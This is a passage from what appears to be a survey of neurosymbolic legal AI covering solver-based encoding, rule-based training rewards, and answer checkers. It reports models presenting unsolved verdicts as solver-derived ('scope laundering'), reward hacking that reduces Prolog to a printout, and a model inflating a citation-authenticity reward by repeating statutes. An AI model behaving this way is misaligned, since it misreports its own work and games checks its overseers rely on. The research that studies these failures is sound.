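Wang and colleagues compared four methods. In the first, the model received the annotators' guidelines and gave a label. In the second, it received the longer instructions for translating into logic but still gave only a label. In the third, it translated the clause and statement into formulas and then gave the verdict itself, despite instructions to get it from the solver. In the fourth, the Z3 solver ran the formulas. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

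| Model | Guidelines only | Longer instructions | Model reasons over formulas | Z3 runs formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 53.2 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 62.2 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 58.8 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 61.5 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves accuracy, but most of their evidence comes from Claude. Reasoning over formulas raised Claude's score by 20 points and the scores of Qwen and Llama by four points or less, while the other two models' scores fell slightly. With Z3, only Claude scored higher than it had with the guidelines alone.

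Even Claude's result is uncertain. The paper reports 74.5% correct with Z3, but in its breakdown of mistakes by type, Claude's mistakes with Z3 add up to 12% of the cases, which would mean 88% correct. Failed programs could explain the gap, but the appendix reports none for Claude after repairs. When Claude reasoned over the formulas itself, its mistakes add up to about 20%, so if the breakdown is right, Z3 did better than Claude's own reasoning.

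The types of mistake are more informative than the totals. The models treated a neutral statement as entailed in 12% to 30% of all cases with the guidelines alone, compared with 1% to 13% with Z3. But with Z3 they more often missed statements that the clause did entail. For Llama, the share of these errors rose from 4% to 27%. A company that wants to know whether a contract allows it to share a document would probably prefer a system that too often answers "the text doesn't settle this" to one that wrongly says it can.

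### Verdicts without a solver, and other failures

The failure that worries Wang and colleagues most is one they call scope laundering. A model writes formulas and reports a verdict as if a solver had derived it, but Z3 reaches a different verdict from the same formulas. The clause about the purpose of disclosure can illustrate this. Its formulas might be:

P: Uses(recipient, info, u) → DisclosedFor(info, u)
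H: Uses(recipient, info, u) → StatedInAgreement(u)

Nothing connects DisclosedFor with StatedInAgreement, so Z3 can make P true and H false, and the verdict is "neutral". A model that outputs "entailed" has used its general knowledge of contracts to connect them. A reader who sees the two formulas and that verdict would reasonably assume that H follows from P.

The rate of scope laundering ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% if cases with invalid programs are excluded. These rates count verdicts that differed from Z3's, so they miss cases in which a model guessed and happened to agree. They can also include cases in which the model's verdict was right but its formulas were incomplete. The paper does not mention a tool for running Z3 in this condition, so the instruction may have been impossible to follow, which would help explain the models'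 answers but not make them faithful. To prevent this particular failure, ordinary software should run the solver and report its verdict directly.

The opposite failure, implicit constraint blindness, occurs when Z3 finds a correct entailment or contradiction that the model misses. Wang and colleagues attribute this to general rules implicit in statements about existence. Suppose one formula means "there is no third party to whom the recipient discloses information", and another means "the recipient's accountant is a third party". Z3 will conclude that the recipient does not disclose to the accountant, because "there is no" covers every third party. A model may miss that implication and answer "neutral". This failure was much rarer, at 0.7% of cases for GPT-OSS and 4.4% for Claude.

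The third failure is faulty code. Z3 requires every object to have a type. If a program declares that "discloses" relates a party to a piece of information and then supplies them in the wrong order, Z3 stops with an error. Wang and colleagues returned each error message to the model up to three times. After that, all of Claude's programs were valid, but 23.6% of DeepSeek's and 28.7% of Llama's were still invalid. "Invalid" includes programs whose premises contradict each other. These must be rejected because every statement follows from a contradiction, so Z3 would "prove" any statement it was given.

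Better models will probably write fewer broken programs, but invented premises are harder to prevent. One model translated a clause that only required each party to return materials on request into formulas that also contained permissions and a rule about obligations surviving the end of the agreement. The prompt encouraged such additions because it included an instruction to write down the assumptions that contracts usually carry. The solver needs some assumptions to reach obvious conclusions, but too many lead it to valid proofs of things the parties never agreed to.

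### Ways to check an encoding

The usual advice is to put a lawyer and a programmer on the same team. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) reports that programmers in French agencies often worked from a specification without looking at the statute. It recommends pair programming, in which the code is written alongside the legal text and the lawyer reviews it as it is written. A lawyer who can follow the code will catch a misreading such as "person" for "debt" before anything else depends on it. Escher's mixed teams suggest that a lawyer who hands over an outline and leaves the testing to the programmer will not catch it. P\
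air programming also won't catch a mistake that both the lawyer and the programmer make.

Test cases require less cooperation. Debtors in Escher's study differ in whether they have a debt from fraud, whether they owe domestic support, and whether they have no education debt, education debt with undue hardship, or education debt without it. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, and a lawyer could have written down the right advice for all of them in an hour. Larger laws have far too many combinations for this, so errors survive in the ones that nobody tests. Bae mentions that Mlang, a compiler for the French tax administration's own rule language, passed all 476 usable tests that the administration's lawyers had written for 2018. Such tests show that a program agrees with the lawyers who wrote them, so a program that repeats their misreading of a provision will still pass.

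Testers who don't know the correct answer can check whether a program's answers are consistent with each other. One project that Bae lists does this with tax software. If two taxpayers differ only in the size of their deductions, the one with the larger deduction should not owe more. This check catches reversed signs and missing limits, but a program that uses last year's threshold could easily pass it.

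Another option is to run two independent encodings on the same cases and have a lawyer review every difference. Unlike Witt's measure, this doesn't flag rules that are worded differently but give the same results. According to Bae, a Catala version of French family benefits matched the official simulator, and work on it revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca, another encoding of French law. The method is good at finding individual mistakes, but it can't find errors that come from an assumption both encoders share, which is a particular risk if both are language models with similar training.

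Round-trip checks automate part of the comparison. One version translates a formula back into prose, encodes the prose again, and uses a solver to test whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, the meaning changed in translation. But if the model originally encoded "may terminate" as "must terminate", the prose will also read "must terminate", the second formula will match the first, and the check will pass. So someone also has to compare the prose with the original clause. Wang and colleagues add that existing work on such checks does not address which unstated assumptions are justified.

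No test can decide between defensible readings, such as issuing one ticket or 180. For such cases, Shay's team recommended that an organisation set standards for automated enforcement and that the code be open to examination. They also cautioned against leaving the coding to outside contractors, because someone with the authority to make rules must decide small details of the code. Witt's assistants marked vague terms with an asterisk and a note that a person must interpret them. Publishing interpretive choices lets people object to them, but programmers can publish only the choices they notice making, so the team that left out "undue hardship" could not have disclosed that omission. Bae reports that researchers working on French housing benefits found small interpretive choices through legal analysis and interviews, without comparing outputs.

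Wang and colleagues suggest using the solver to find such choices. When a verdict is "neutral", the solver would search for the smallest set of assumptions that would change the verdict and show them to a lawyer. For the clause about the purpose of disclosure, the lawyer would only have to decide whether the agreement states that purpose. Wang and colleagues have not yet tested this. The method would also miss any assumption that the model had already invented, because the verdict would be "entailed" and the solver would not search. The solver's unsatisfiable core, the set of formulas behind the proof, would help in that case. A lawyer could check each formula against the contract and strike out any that state something the parties never wrote.

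## Experiments that use rules and proof checkers in training

In the hybrid systems described so far, developers connected the rule engine only after they had finished training the language model. The engine could do the model's arithmetic or reject its programs, but it did not change the model. The training-signal design uses the engine's results to adjust the model's parameters. If this works, the model should make fewer mistakes even without the engine.

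### Rewards from ratings and rewards from running a program

When developers train on human ratings, a second model predicts which answers people will prefer, and its score, r, is the reward. For a question x and two answers A and B, the prediction usually has this form:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

If A scores two points higher than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. Whether an answer is correct affects r only through the judgments of the people who compared the answers, which is how Wen's models learned to win approval for wrong answers.

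A reward from execution doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. The language model writes a program y, a computer runs it, and the reward is

R(x, y) = 1 if the output of y matches the known answer to x, and 0 otherwise.

Persuasive comments in the program earn nothing. But this reward ignores how the program reached its output. Suppose the question is whether Ben gets the heating allowance, and the model writes:

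```
entitled(P) :- income(P, I), I =< 500.
```

The Act sets the limit at 1,500 and excludes Ben because he is a student. This program has the wrong limit and no rule about students. Ben earns 900, so the program refuses him under its wrong limit. Because refusal is the correct outcome, the program gets full marks, and training makes the wrong rule more probable.

The remedy is to test one encoding on many cases. This program fails on Ana, who earns 1,400 and should get the allowance. A claimant who earns exactly 1,500 shows whether the model wrote "less than" instead of "at most". A student with a child and an income of 1,600 shows whether it failed to apply the limit to carers. Someone who knows the Act has to choose such cases. Heydari and Leowald point out that software can generate hundreds of thousands of claimants, covering cases where each exception applies and cases where it doesn't,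 but the right answers have to come from another source.

The answers used in training can come from an encoding that experts have already written. A computer can invent claimants, run the encoding and record the results, as Kordjamshidi and colleagues did for their altered tax cases. The model will then also learn any mistakes in the encoding. Answers can also come from past decisions, but courts can overturn these. Heydari and Leowald mention a dispute over whether a dredge is a "vessel". A US court of appeals held that it was not, because an earlier ruling on a similar platform had settled the point. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2005. Developers who trained a model on the appeals court's answer in 2004 would have rewarded it for giving the wrong answer.

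### DeonticBench's training runs

Dou and colleagues tested finished models and also trained an open 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on DeonticBench, their collection of tax, airline, housing and immigration tasks. They kept the hard test questions out of the training data.

The training had up to three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the benchmark's reference Prolog programs token by token. In preference training, it learned to favour a reference program over one that the original model had written for the same task. In reinforcement learning, it wrote five programs for each task, and Prolog ran them. A program scored 1 if it printed the right answer and 0 if it ran but gave a wrong answer. If it crashed, it could score up to 0.2, depending on how many of its predicates also appeared in the reference program.

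The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each program's score. If one program is right and scores 1, one crashes and scores 0.1, and three give wrong answers and score 0, the average is 0.22. The right program ends up with +0.78, the crashed one with −0.12 and the wrong ones with −0.22 each. This reward penalizes a crash slightly less than a wrong answer, which suits a field where a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer.

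The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 80 hard airline tasks and the 35 hard tax calculations.

| Training | Airline, Prolog with examples | Airline, Prolog without | Airline, direct | Tax, Prolog with examples | Tax, Prolog without | Tax, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 4.4 |
| Supervised | 53.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 9.9 |
| Supervised, preference | 58.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 7.1 |
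| Supervised, reinforcement | 55.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| All three | 60.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 6.5 |

Most of the rise from 16% to 60% on airline fees came from training the model to copy reference programs. Dou and colleagues had used Prolog to help select those programs, keeping only ones that ran and gave the official answer, but Prolog gave the model no feedback at this stage. The other two stages added about seven points, less than the margin of error of roughly ten points either way. Without worked examples in the prompt, the trained model still got almost every airline task wrong, so it had apparently learned to adapt an existing encoding of the fee schedule rather than write its own.

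Accuracy on tax calculations stayed below 10% with every training method. One reason may be that the reinforcement-learning stage cut programs off at 1,024 tokens, while the reference programs for the hard tax cases average 1,236. Another possible reason is that the model learns little from a group of five programs that are all wrong. If it solves a task 5% of the time, about 77% of its groups will contain no correct program. Heydari and Leowald propose sampling again until a group contains both successes and failures, which would help but take more computing time. Neither problem explains why supervised fine-tuning also failed on tax.

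The direct-answer columns are the best test of whether the rewards changed how the model reasons about rules. Adding reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning did not improve direct answers in any of the benchmark's fields. On the yes-or-no tax questions, the fully trained model scored 54 with Prolog and examples, up from 29, but the untrained model scored 63 by answering directly. With only 30 such questions, that difference could be chance.

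The reward also had the same weakness as the program that refused Ben. Of DeonticBench's 6,232 tasks, 5,832 have only two possible answers. A program that ignores the statute and prints "yes" gets full marks whenever the answer is yes. The instructions for the housing tasks prohibit this, but the reward does not enforce them.

### Correct answers with hardly any Prolog

A model rewarded only for correct output can work out the answer itself and use the rule engine for little more than printing it. Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) found this in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, where they trained a three-billion-parameter model on 1,750 school arithmetic problems and varied both its instructions and its rewards. They also checked each program the model wrote for structure, meaning at least one predicate besides the one that returns the answer, and at least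 one arithmetic constraint.

The next table shows three of the combinations on 375 other problems. The model had up to 20 attempts at each problem and stopped at the first program that returned a number.

| Instructions | Reward | Correct answers | Programs with structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason in numbered steps | Answer, syntax and format | 89.9% | 1.6% |
| Write every number as a named fact | Answer, syntax and format | 66.9% | 94.7% |
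| Review the reasoning before writing code | Also structure, with a penalty for typing in the answer | 87.7% | 91.5% |

In the first row, the model worked the problem out in ordinary language and gave Prolog only the final sum. In a benefits case, a model doing the same would argue in prose that Ana qualifies and then submit the program `entitled(ana).` Prolog would confirm it, but the trace would contain only that fact. Mellgren and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage.

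They conclude that developers have to trade accuracy for programs that people can audit. The third row, also from their results, suggests that the loss of accuracy can be small, with only eight fewer correct answers than the first row. The gap was larger when the model had a single attempt, at 72% for the third row against 85% for the first. The structure score also makes the third row look better than it is, because the reward used the same analysis program as the test. A model can still satisfy that program with one predicate that contributes little to the answer.

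Reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning here. Training the same starting model on the same data to copy reference programs reached 79% at best. Heydari and Leowald expect the same in law, because they regard supervised fine-tuning as a warm start that mainly teaches a model to reproduce the examples it has seen. DeonticBench's results give little support to that expectation so far, though they may not be a fair test of reinforcement learning.

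### Checkable rewards for legal answers

Other researchers reward legal answers without using a rule engine. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, trained a model with seven billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, many of them from China's judicial examination. The reward was

R = 0.9 × answer + 0.1 × format + 0.1 × legal validity

A program can check the first two terms, which are each 0 or 1. Another language model gives the validity score, which is 0, 1 or 2. An answer with the right option and worthless reasoning therefore earns 1.0 out of a possible 1.2, while an answer with the wrong option earns at most 0.3, even if its reasoning is excellent.

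Across three Chinese legal benchmarks, the model's average score rose from 46.6% to 48.0% with supervised fine-tuning and to 50.4% with reinforcement learning. It reached 53.2% when the model could also generate several answers and revise them, which requires no further training. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate the individual steps in the model's legal reasoning, so the gain might come from knowing more law, reasoning better or guessing better among the options.

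In a larger experiment, described in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 2.73 million examples taken from Chinese judicial documents. On a benchmark of 3,462 real cases, its score rose from 0.641 to 0.779, above the 0.747 of Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the rise, bringing the score to 0.767. The written reasoning in the examples was about four times as long as the final answers, so ordinary training gave the reasoning most of the weight. Weighting the two parts equally during fine-tuning added 0.027, more than twice what reinforcement learning added afterwards.

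Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on Heydari and Leowald's claim that models cannot game a deterministic checker. One of their rewards was the share of a response's statute citations that were authentic, which they calculated by checking each statute's name, number and wording against a database. When they kept this reward on throughout training, the share rose from 0.542 to 0.934, but the score for applying the right statutes barely moved, from 0.667 to 0.669.

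The model had learned to repeat citations. Its citations per response rose from about three to more than twelve, and it mentioned each correct and relevant statute almost five times on average. If a response cites two real statutes and two invented ones, the share of authentic citations is 0.5. If it then repeats a real one eight times, ten of its twelve citations are authentic and the share rises to 0.83, although both inventions are still in the text. The fault was in the choice of reward, since repetition raised the share even when the checker judged every citation correctly. Once someone noticed the problem, counting each statute only once would have fixed it.

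Hu and colleagues reduced the problem by switching off each extra reward once the model stopped improving on separate cases, then returning to its best earlier version. The authentic share ended lower, at 0.761, and the score for applying the right statutes rose to 0.681.

Checkable rewards also become scarcer as legal tasks get harder. *LegalOne* (2026) used five reinforcement-learning tasks, arranged from easy to hard. The scoring began with objective measures and ended with a rubric for the whole response, which requires the kind of judgment that checkable rewards are meant to avoid.

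### Proof checkers in mathematics

Mathematics provides the best evidence that formal checking can help train a language model. Heydari and Leowald cite DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which was rewarded in training only when the proof checker Lean accepted its proofs. It solved 88.9% of the problems in a standard test of formal proof. Another system, Aristotle, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and Lean verified its proofs.

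By late 2026, AI systems were solving open research problems and writing the proofs in Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which had been a central open question in group theory. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a preprint in November 2026 claiming that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. If so, multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer. Lean has checked a narrower version of the result. For the ten earlier results, OpenAI's model formalised each argument after finding it. These results therefore show how Lean can check finished work, while the evidence for using it as a source of rewards comes from systems such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

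Lean greatly reduces what people have to read to check a result. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader who wants to confirm that OpenAI's ten results mean what they should can compare twelve formal statements with the originals instead of working through 249 pages of argument. This comparison is needed because Lean certifies only the formal statement it receives, which may differ from the one in the paper. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that the Lean version of the matrix result covers calculations without division, while the theorem in the paper also allows division. Experts therefore still have to check the wider theorem by reading the proof.

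In law, most of the work is checking that the formal rules match the statute. A proof checker can verify that a proof establishes a given formal statement. But a model that encodes a statute writes the formal statement itself, and no program can confirm that it means the same as the Act. AlphaProof also had to translate problems into Lean, but it could tolerate bad translations because a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical problem, and the system can learn from proving or disproving it. A model trained on a mistranslated benefit rule would learn the wrong law.

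Lean also takes a theorem's assumptions as given, whereas a court often has to decide whether the facts are true, such as whether Ana's daughter lives with her when witnesses disagree. A mathematician can define a term in any consistent way for the purposes of a proof, but a programmer can't settle the meaning of a vague legal term this way. Defining "cares for a child" as "has the child at least four nights a week" would add a rule that Parliament did not make.

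Heydari and Leowald reply that courts gradually do this defining through precedent. They imagine a court that has banned a moped from the park because its motor and speed endanger pedestrians, although people ride it for recreation. As in Horty's reason model, the decision gives danger priority over recreation, so a later court must also ban a motorised scooter that raises the same two considerations. A checker could confirm that the precedent requires this second ban. They expect the unsettled area to shrink as such rulings accumulate.

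It probably shrinks for familiar disputes, and rewards based on settled rankings could work there. But someone still has to decide whether the scooter is dangerous in the same way as the moped. Their own ambulance example raises a consideration that no earlier court has weighed, so the ranking leaves the question open. The dredge shows that a ranking can also be overturned.

### Whether encoded rules would act as a compiler for law

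Gorissen, of the company Legalese, makes a similar argument. He credits compilers with making language models good at programming, and he expects L4 to do the same for law. AI would help people write rules in L4 and improve by testing its own legal reasoning against them. The improved AI would then make the next rules easier to write.

A compiler alone would miss some serious mistakes. Gorissen's sample rule denies benefits to anyone who has been disqualified. If a model leaves out the "not" in that rule, the program still compiles, but it will pay only people who have been disqualified. L4 has commands for writing tests, and one test with a disqualified applicant would expose the mistake if a person supplies the expected answer.

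The argument also conflates using a rule to answer questions with using it to train a model. In the translation design, an AI agent calls a finished L4 rule and gets a reliable answer, but the agent's parameters stay the same, so it doesn't get better at law. To get the improvement that Gorissen describes, a developer would have to collect the rule's verdicts and train a model on them, and he reports no such training.

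The strongest support for Gorissen's view is the large improvement that Han and colleagues saw once models could compare their encodings of tax forms with sample returns. The models got this feedback while drafting and were not trained on it, but the result shows that running a faulty encoding can give a model a lot of information about its faults. For most laws, no existing software could supply the samples, and lawyers have rarely had a reason to write tests for statutes as software developers do for their programs. If Gorissen is right about the loop, governments and companies would need to publish large numbers of worked cases with agreed answers, whichever language they used for the rules.

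### Training a model to follow written law

Developers can also train a model to respect the law without encoding any of it. Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues proposed "law-following AI" in 2025. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises it, AI agents should refuse to break the law even when breaking it would serve the person they work for. The argument draws on the law of agency, which assumes that human agents have their own duty to obey the law. Without that duty, an employer could profit from harming others by having an agent do the illegal work.

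Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic described in 2022, trains a language model on a list of written principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles, and developers fine-tune it on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Developers train a reward model on these choices and use it for reinforcement learning. The principles could include legal duties, such as a ban on helping employers to withhold wages.

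Mathematically, this is the same as training on human ratings, except that r now predicts another model's judgments under a written text. The model learns law statistically, without a rule engine, so the method can cover words such as "reasonable", which a rule engine cannot score. But it shares the main weakness of training on ratings, because a model can learn to satisfy the judging model without complying with the principle. The finished model also produces no record of which rule it applied.

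Some laws are hard to use in training, whether developers write them as principles or as code. Kolt and Caputo point out that many offences depend on intent, which does not transfer easily to AI systems. Existing law may also permit actions that are harmless when people take them but damaging when AI systems take them very quickly or in large numbers. For example, many AI agents could learn to get around safeguards that legislators designed to stop human traders and firms from manipulating markets. A model trained to obey the letter of those laws might still cause the harm.

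Training on principles also addresses different failures from training with rewards from execution. Training on principles could teach an AI agent to refuse to help an employer underpay staff. It would do little to make the agent calculate their overtime correctly, because the judging model compares answers with a principle and does not do the calculation.

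## Experiments that use rules to check a model's answers or actions

Training can make a model's mistakes rarer, but it can't guarantee that the next answer is correct. A checking system leaves the trained model unchanged and uses explicit rules to decide whether to accept its proposal, which may be an answer, a step in an argument or a movement of a robot arm. The system first extracts the claims in the answer or predicts the effects of the action. It then maps these to the terms used in the rules, and a rule engine tests them. Depending on the result, the system accepts the proposal, rejects it or sends it back for repair. In most of the tested systems, a neural network does the extracting and mapping, so the rule engine can only test what the network gives it.

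### Amazon's check on a chatbot's answer

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a checker called Automated Reasoning checks. An, Bayless and colleagues explain it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, using the admission policy of an invented park. Entry costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy $1 credits for 60 cents, in batches of five, and use them for up to half of the fee, but their discount then falls to 25%. A 10% tax applies to whatever they spend. A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot answers no.

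A language model has already turned the policy into logical rules, M, which an expert can correct. Three language models now separately translate the conversation into premises, P (senior, low season, $35.40), and a claim, C (this visitor cannot enter). An SMT solver then returns a verdict:

- Valid: M and P entail C.
- Invalid: M and P entail the opposite of C.
- Satisfiable: M and P entail neither.
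- Impossible: P contradicts M.

If the three translations differ in meaning, the system reports an ambiguity instead.

The visitor would pay $35.75 without credits, which is 35 cents too much, and $35.34 with 15 credits. The solver returns "satisfiable" along with both scenarios because the rules treat the use of credits as an unknown fact. Most people would simply call the chatbot's answer wrong, since the visitor is free to buy credits. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, wrongly judged the answer valid.

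### False approvals and false rejections

The Amazon team measured error rates on 563 answers to questions about policy documents, 377 of them valid. They made most of the invalid answers by altering valid ones, for example by removing a necessary condition. They ran each check three times and did not correct the encoded policies by hand. The table compares the checker with language models that judged the same answers directly.

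| Checker | Valid answers approved | Bad answers approved | Approvals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations must agree | 14.9% | 1.8% | 94.4% |
| Amazon, one translation | 28.0% | 4.8% | 92.2% |
| Language-model judge, three verdicts must agree | 32.4% | 5.4% | 92.4% |
| Language-model judge, one verdict, extended reasoning | 55.0% | 8.8% | 92.7% |

In its strictest setting, Amazon's checker approved few bad answers but failed to approve 85% of the valid ones. The paper's main figure, a "soundness" of 99.4%, means that ten of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals, so a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. The last column is more useful to an operator deciding how far to trust an approval, and it shows that about one approval in 18 was wrong. That share would be lower for a chatbot that gave fewer bad answers, since a third of the answers in this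 test were bad.

The rate of false approvals is low largely because the logic check approves so few answers. Randomly discarding about three-quarters of the approvals from the judge with extended reasoning would leave it approving the same 14.9% of valid answers and about 2.4% of bad ones, or 13 wrong approvals instead of ten. Unlike the judge, the logic check also provides a counterexample that a person can check, such as the visitor with 15 credits.

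AWS promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeated the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). On the paper's benchmark, the strictest setting had a soundness near 99%, but it detected 14.9% of correct responses, and 42.4% of its decisions were right.

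An and colleagues defend the low approval rate by arguing that a chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the question to a person. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service only returns findings, without blocking anything, and the customer decides what to do with them.

Revision worked fairly well on policies from six businesses, where the share of answers that the checker approved rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. But repeated revision could lead a chatbot to write whatever the checker accepts. One result suggests that this happened less with Amazon's checker than with the alternatives. The benchmark includes 14 questions that cannot be answered from the documents. After up to ten rounds, Amazon's checker approved an answer to one of them, three language-model judges acting together approved answers to nine, and three other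 methods approved answers to all 14.

Correcting the encoded policy also helps. In a test on Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of expert corrections raised the number of valid answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44, and reduced the number of bad answers approved from 2 to 0 out of 18. The experts had seen about two-thirds of the test questions while making their corrections, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller. The policy denies refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, but later makes exceptions, such as for passengers whom the airline refused to board. The automatic encoding had kept both rules without making the second an exception to the first, an error the experts could fix.

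### Valid answers that are false or misleading

A statement can be judged "valid" even if its premises are false, because the check assumes they are true. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives the example of a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The check may pass this statement because the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. AWS also warns that the service ignores text unrelated to the policy. If a chatbot states the refund rule correctly and then invents a phone number for claims, the verdict on the refund doesn't cover the number.

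The encoding can also be wrong when the verdict is right, as with some of DeonticBench's reference programs. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, compared 950 encodings by language models with reference versions. In 260 of them, the solver gave the same verdict as for the reference, but the two versions were not logically equivalent. They trained a language model to detect such encodings. Given one equivalent and one faulty encoding, it scores the equivalent one higher about 96% of the time. This is useful, but it makes the formal check depend on a second, statistical check.

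A true claim can follow from a correct encoding and still mislead. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that people routinely infer more from a statement than it entails. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman who is not a student that she will get the heating allowance if her income is below 1,000. This follows from the Act, whose limit is 1,500, but if she earns 1,200 she would probably not apply. Chan and colleagues suggest using language models to catch such statements, because the models tend to draw the same inferences as people.

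### VeriCoT's check on each step of an argument

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks every step of the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, whereas Amazon's service checks a chatbot's claims against a policy. VeriCoT translates each step into logic and uses a solver to test whether it follows from the steps already accepted. If it does not, a language model looks for a missing premise in the source document or in common sense, and the solver tries again. The argument passes only if every step follows.

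In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the model concludes that he is at most 18 in 2023. The solver cannot derive this from the year of birth alone, so the system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. If the model had written "at most 15", the step would fail because nothing supports it. The paper says that the solver would report a contradiction, but the two claims are consistent, because someone who is at most 15 is also at most 18.

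The test ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on logic puzzles, biomedical questions and the SARA tax cases. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Questions | Arguments that passed | Correct, all answers | Correct, passed answers | Share of correct answers passed | Share of wrong answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 56% | 11% |
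| Biomedical | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 26% | 21% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 17% | 10% |

On the logic puzzles, passing the check was strong evidence that an answer was right. On biomedical questions, wrong answers passed nearly as often as correct ones, so the check was almost useless as a filter. On tax law, a pass raised the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 87%, but about 85% of the arguments did not pass. Some of the rejected answers were correct but badly reasoned, so rejecting them was not always a mistake.

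When the model revised its reasoning using the solver's findings, the pass rate on tax law rose to 25.2%, but accuracy rose only from 80.0% to 81.4%. The premises that the system adds are another weakness. A language-model judge found 16% of the common-sense premises in the tax cases unacceptable.

### Prosecution, defence and solver in Chinese criminal cases

*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes L4L, a system in which one language-model agent seeks a conviction in a criminal case and another seeks an acquittal. Each extracts facts from the case description and proposes applicable articles of Chinese criminal law. Another model translates these into formulas, and the Z3 solver tests which articles and clauses are consistent with the facts. If the test fails, the solver returns the conflicting formulas for correction.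 A judge agent then writes the verdict and sentence, using the solver's result, official interpretations and similar cases.

The March 2026 version of L4L uses GPT-5.2 throughout. This table compares it with GPT-5.2 alone on one set of real cases. "Specific" provisions define offences such as drug trafficking, while "general" ones cover matters such as voluntary surrender.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 alone | L4L | L4L without the solver |
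|---|---|---|---|
| F1, specific provisions | 75.5 | 79.0 | 61.0 |
| F1, general provisions | 31.1 | 39.1 | 25.3 |
| Sentencing error (months) | 8.8 | 8.3 | 20.9 |

For specific provisions, L4L was right about 81% of those it named, compared with 71% for GPT-5.2 alone. It found 77% of the provisions that applied, while GPT-5.2 found 81%. A filter that removes many wrong provisions and a few right ones would produce this pattern. The improvement in sentencing was only about two weeks. The last column overstates the solver's value, because L4L without the solver did much worse than GPT-5.2 alone. The agents and translations had apparently introduced errors that the solver then removed. L4L also used similar cases and official interpretations, so the solver may not account for all of the remaining gain.

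The paper's worked example contains a mistake that no solver could catch. Gong Qiang sold 10 grams of MDMA, but both opposing agents recorded 6. Both amounts are below the 20-gram threshold in the example, so the mistake did not change the result. If he had sold 22 grams and the agents had recorded 18, the solver would have proved that the wrong clause applied.

The solver's test is also weaker than it appears, because it selects a clause that is consistent with the facts even if the facts do not establish it. It also tries the harshest clauses first. If the weight of the drugs were missing and had no default value, the solver could choose a weight that satisfied the harshest clause. The judge agent makes the final decision, and in about 5% of cases its decision did not follow the solver's formal result.

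### A robot arm that must stay out of one cell

A system can also use legal rules to check physical actions before a machine performs them. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, built the Legislated Planner at Cognizant AI Lab to do this. In a simulation, a robot arm pushes a cube across a three-by-three grid. The rules forbid pushing the cube into the centre cell. When a sign turns yellow, the arm must first push the cube to a checkpoint. If the cube has stayed out of the centre when it reaches the checkpoint, the sign turns green and the arm may push it into the centre. Otherwise, the sign turns red and the arm must stop.

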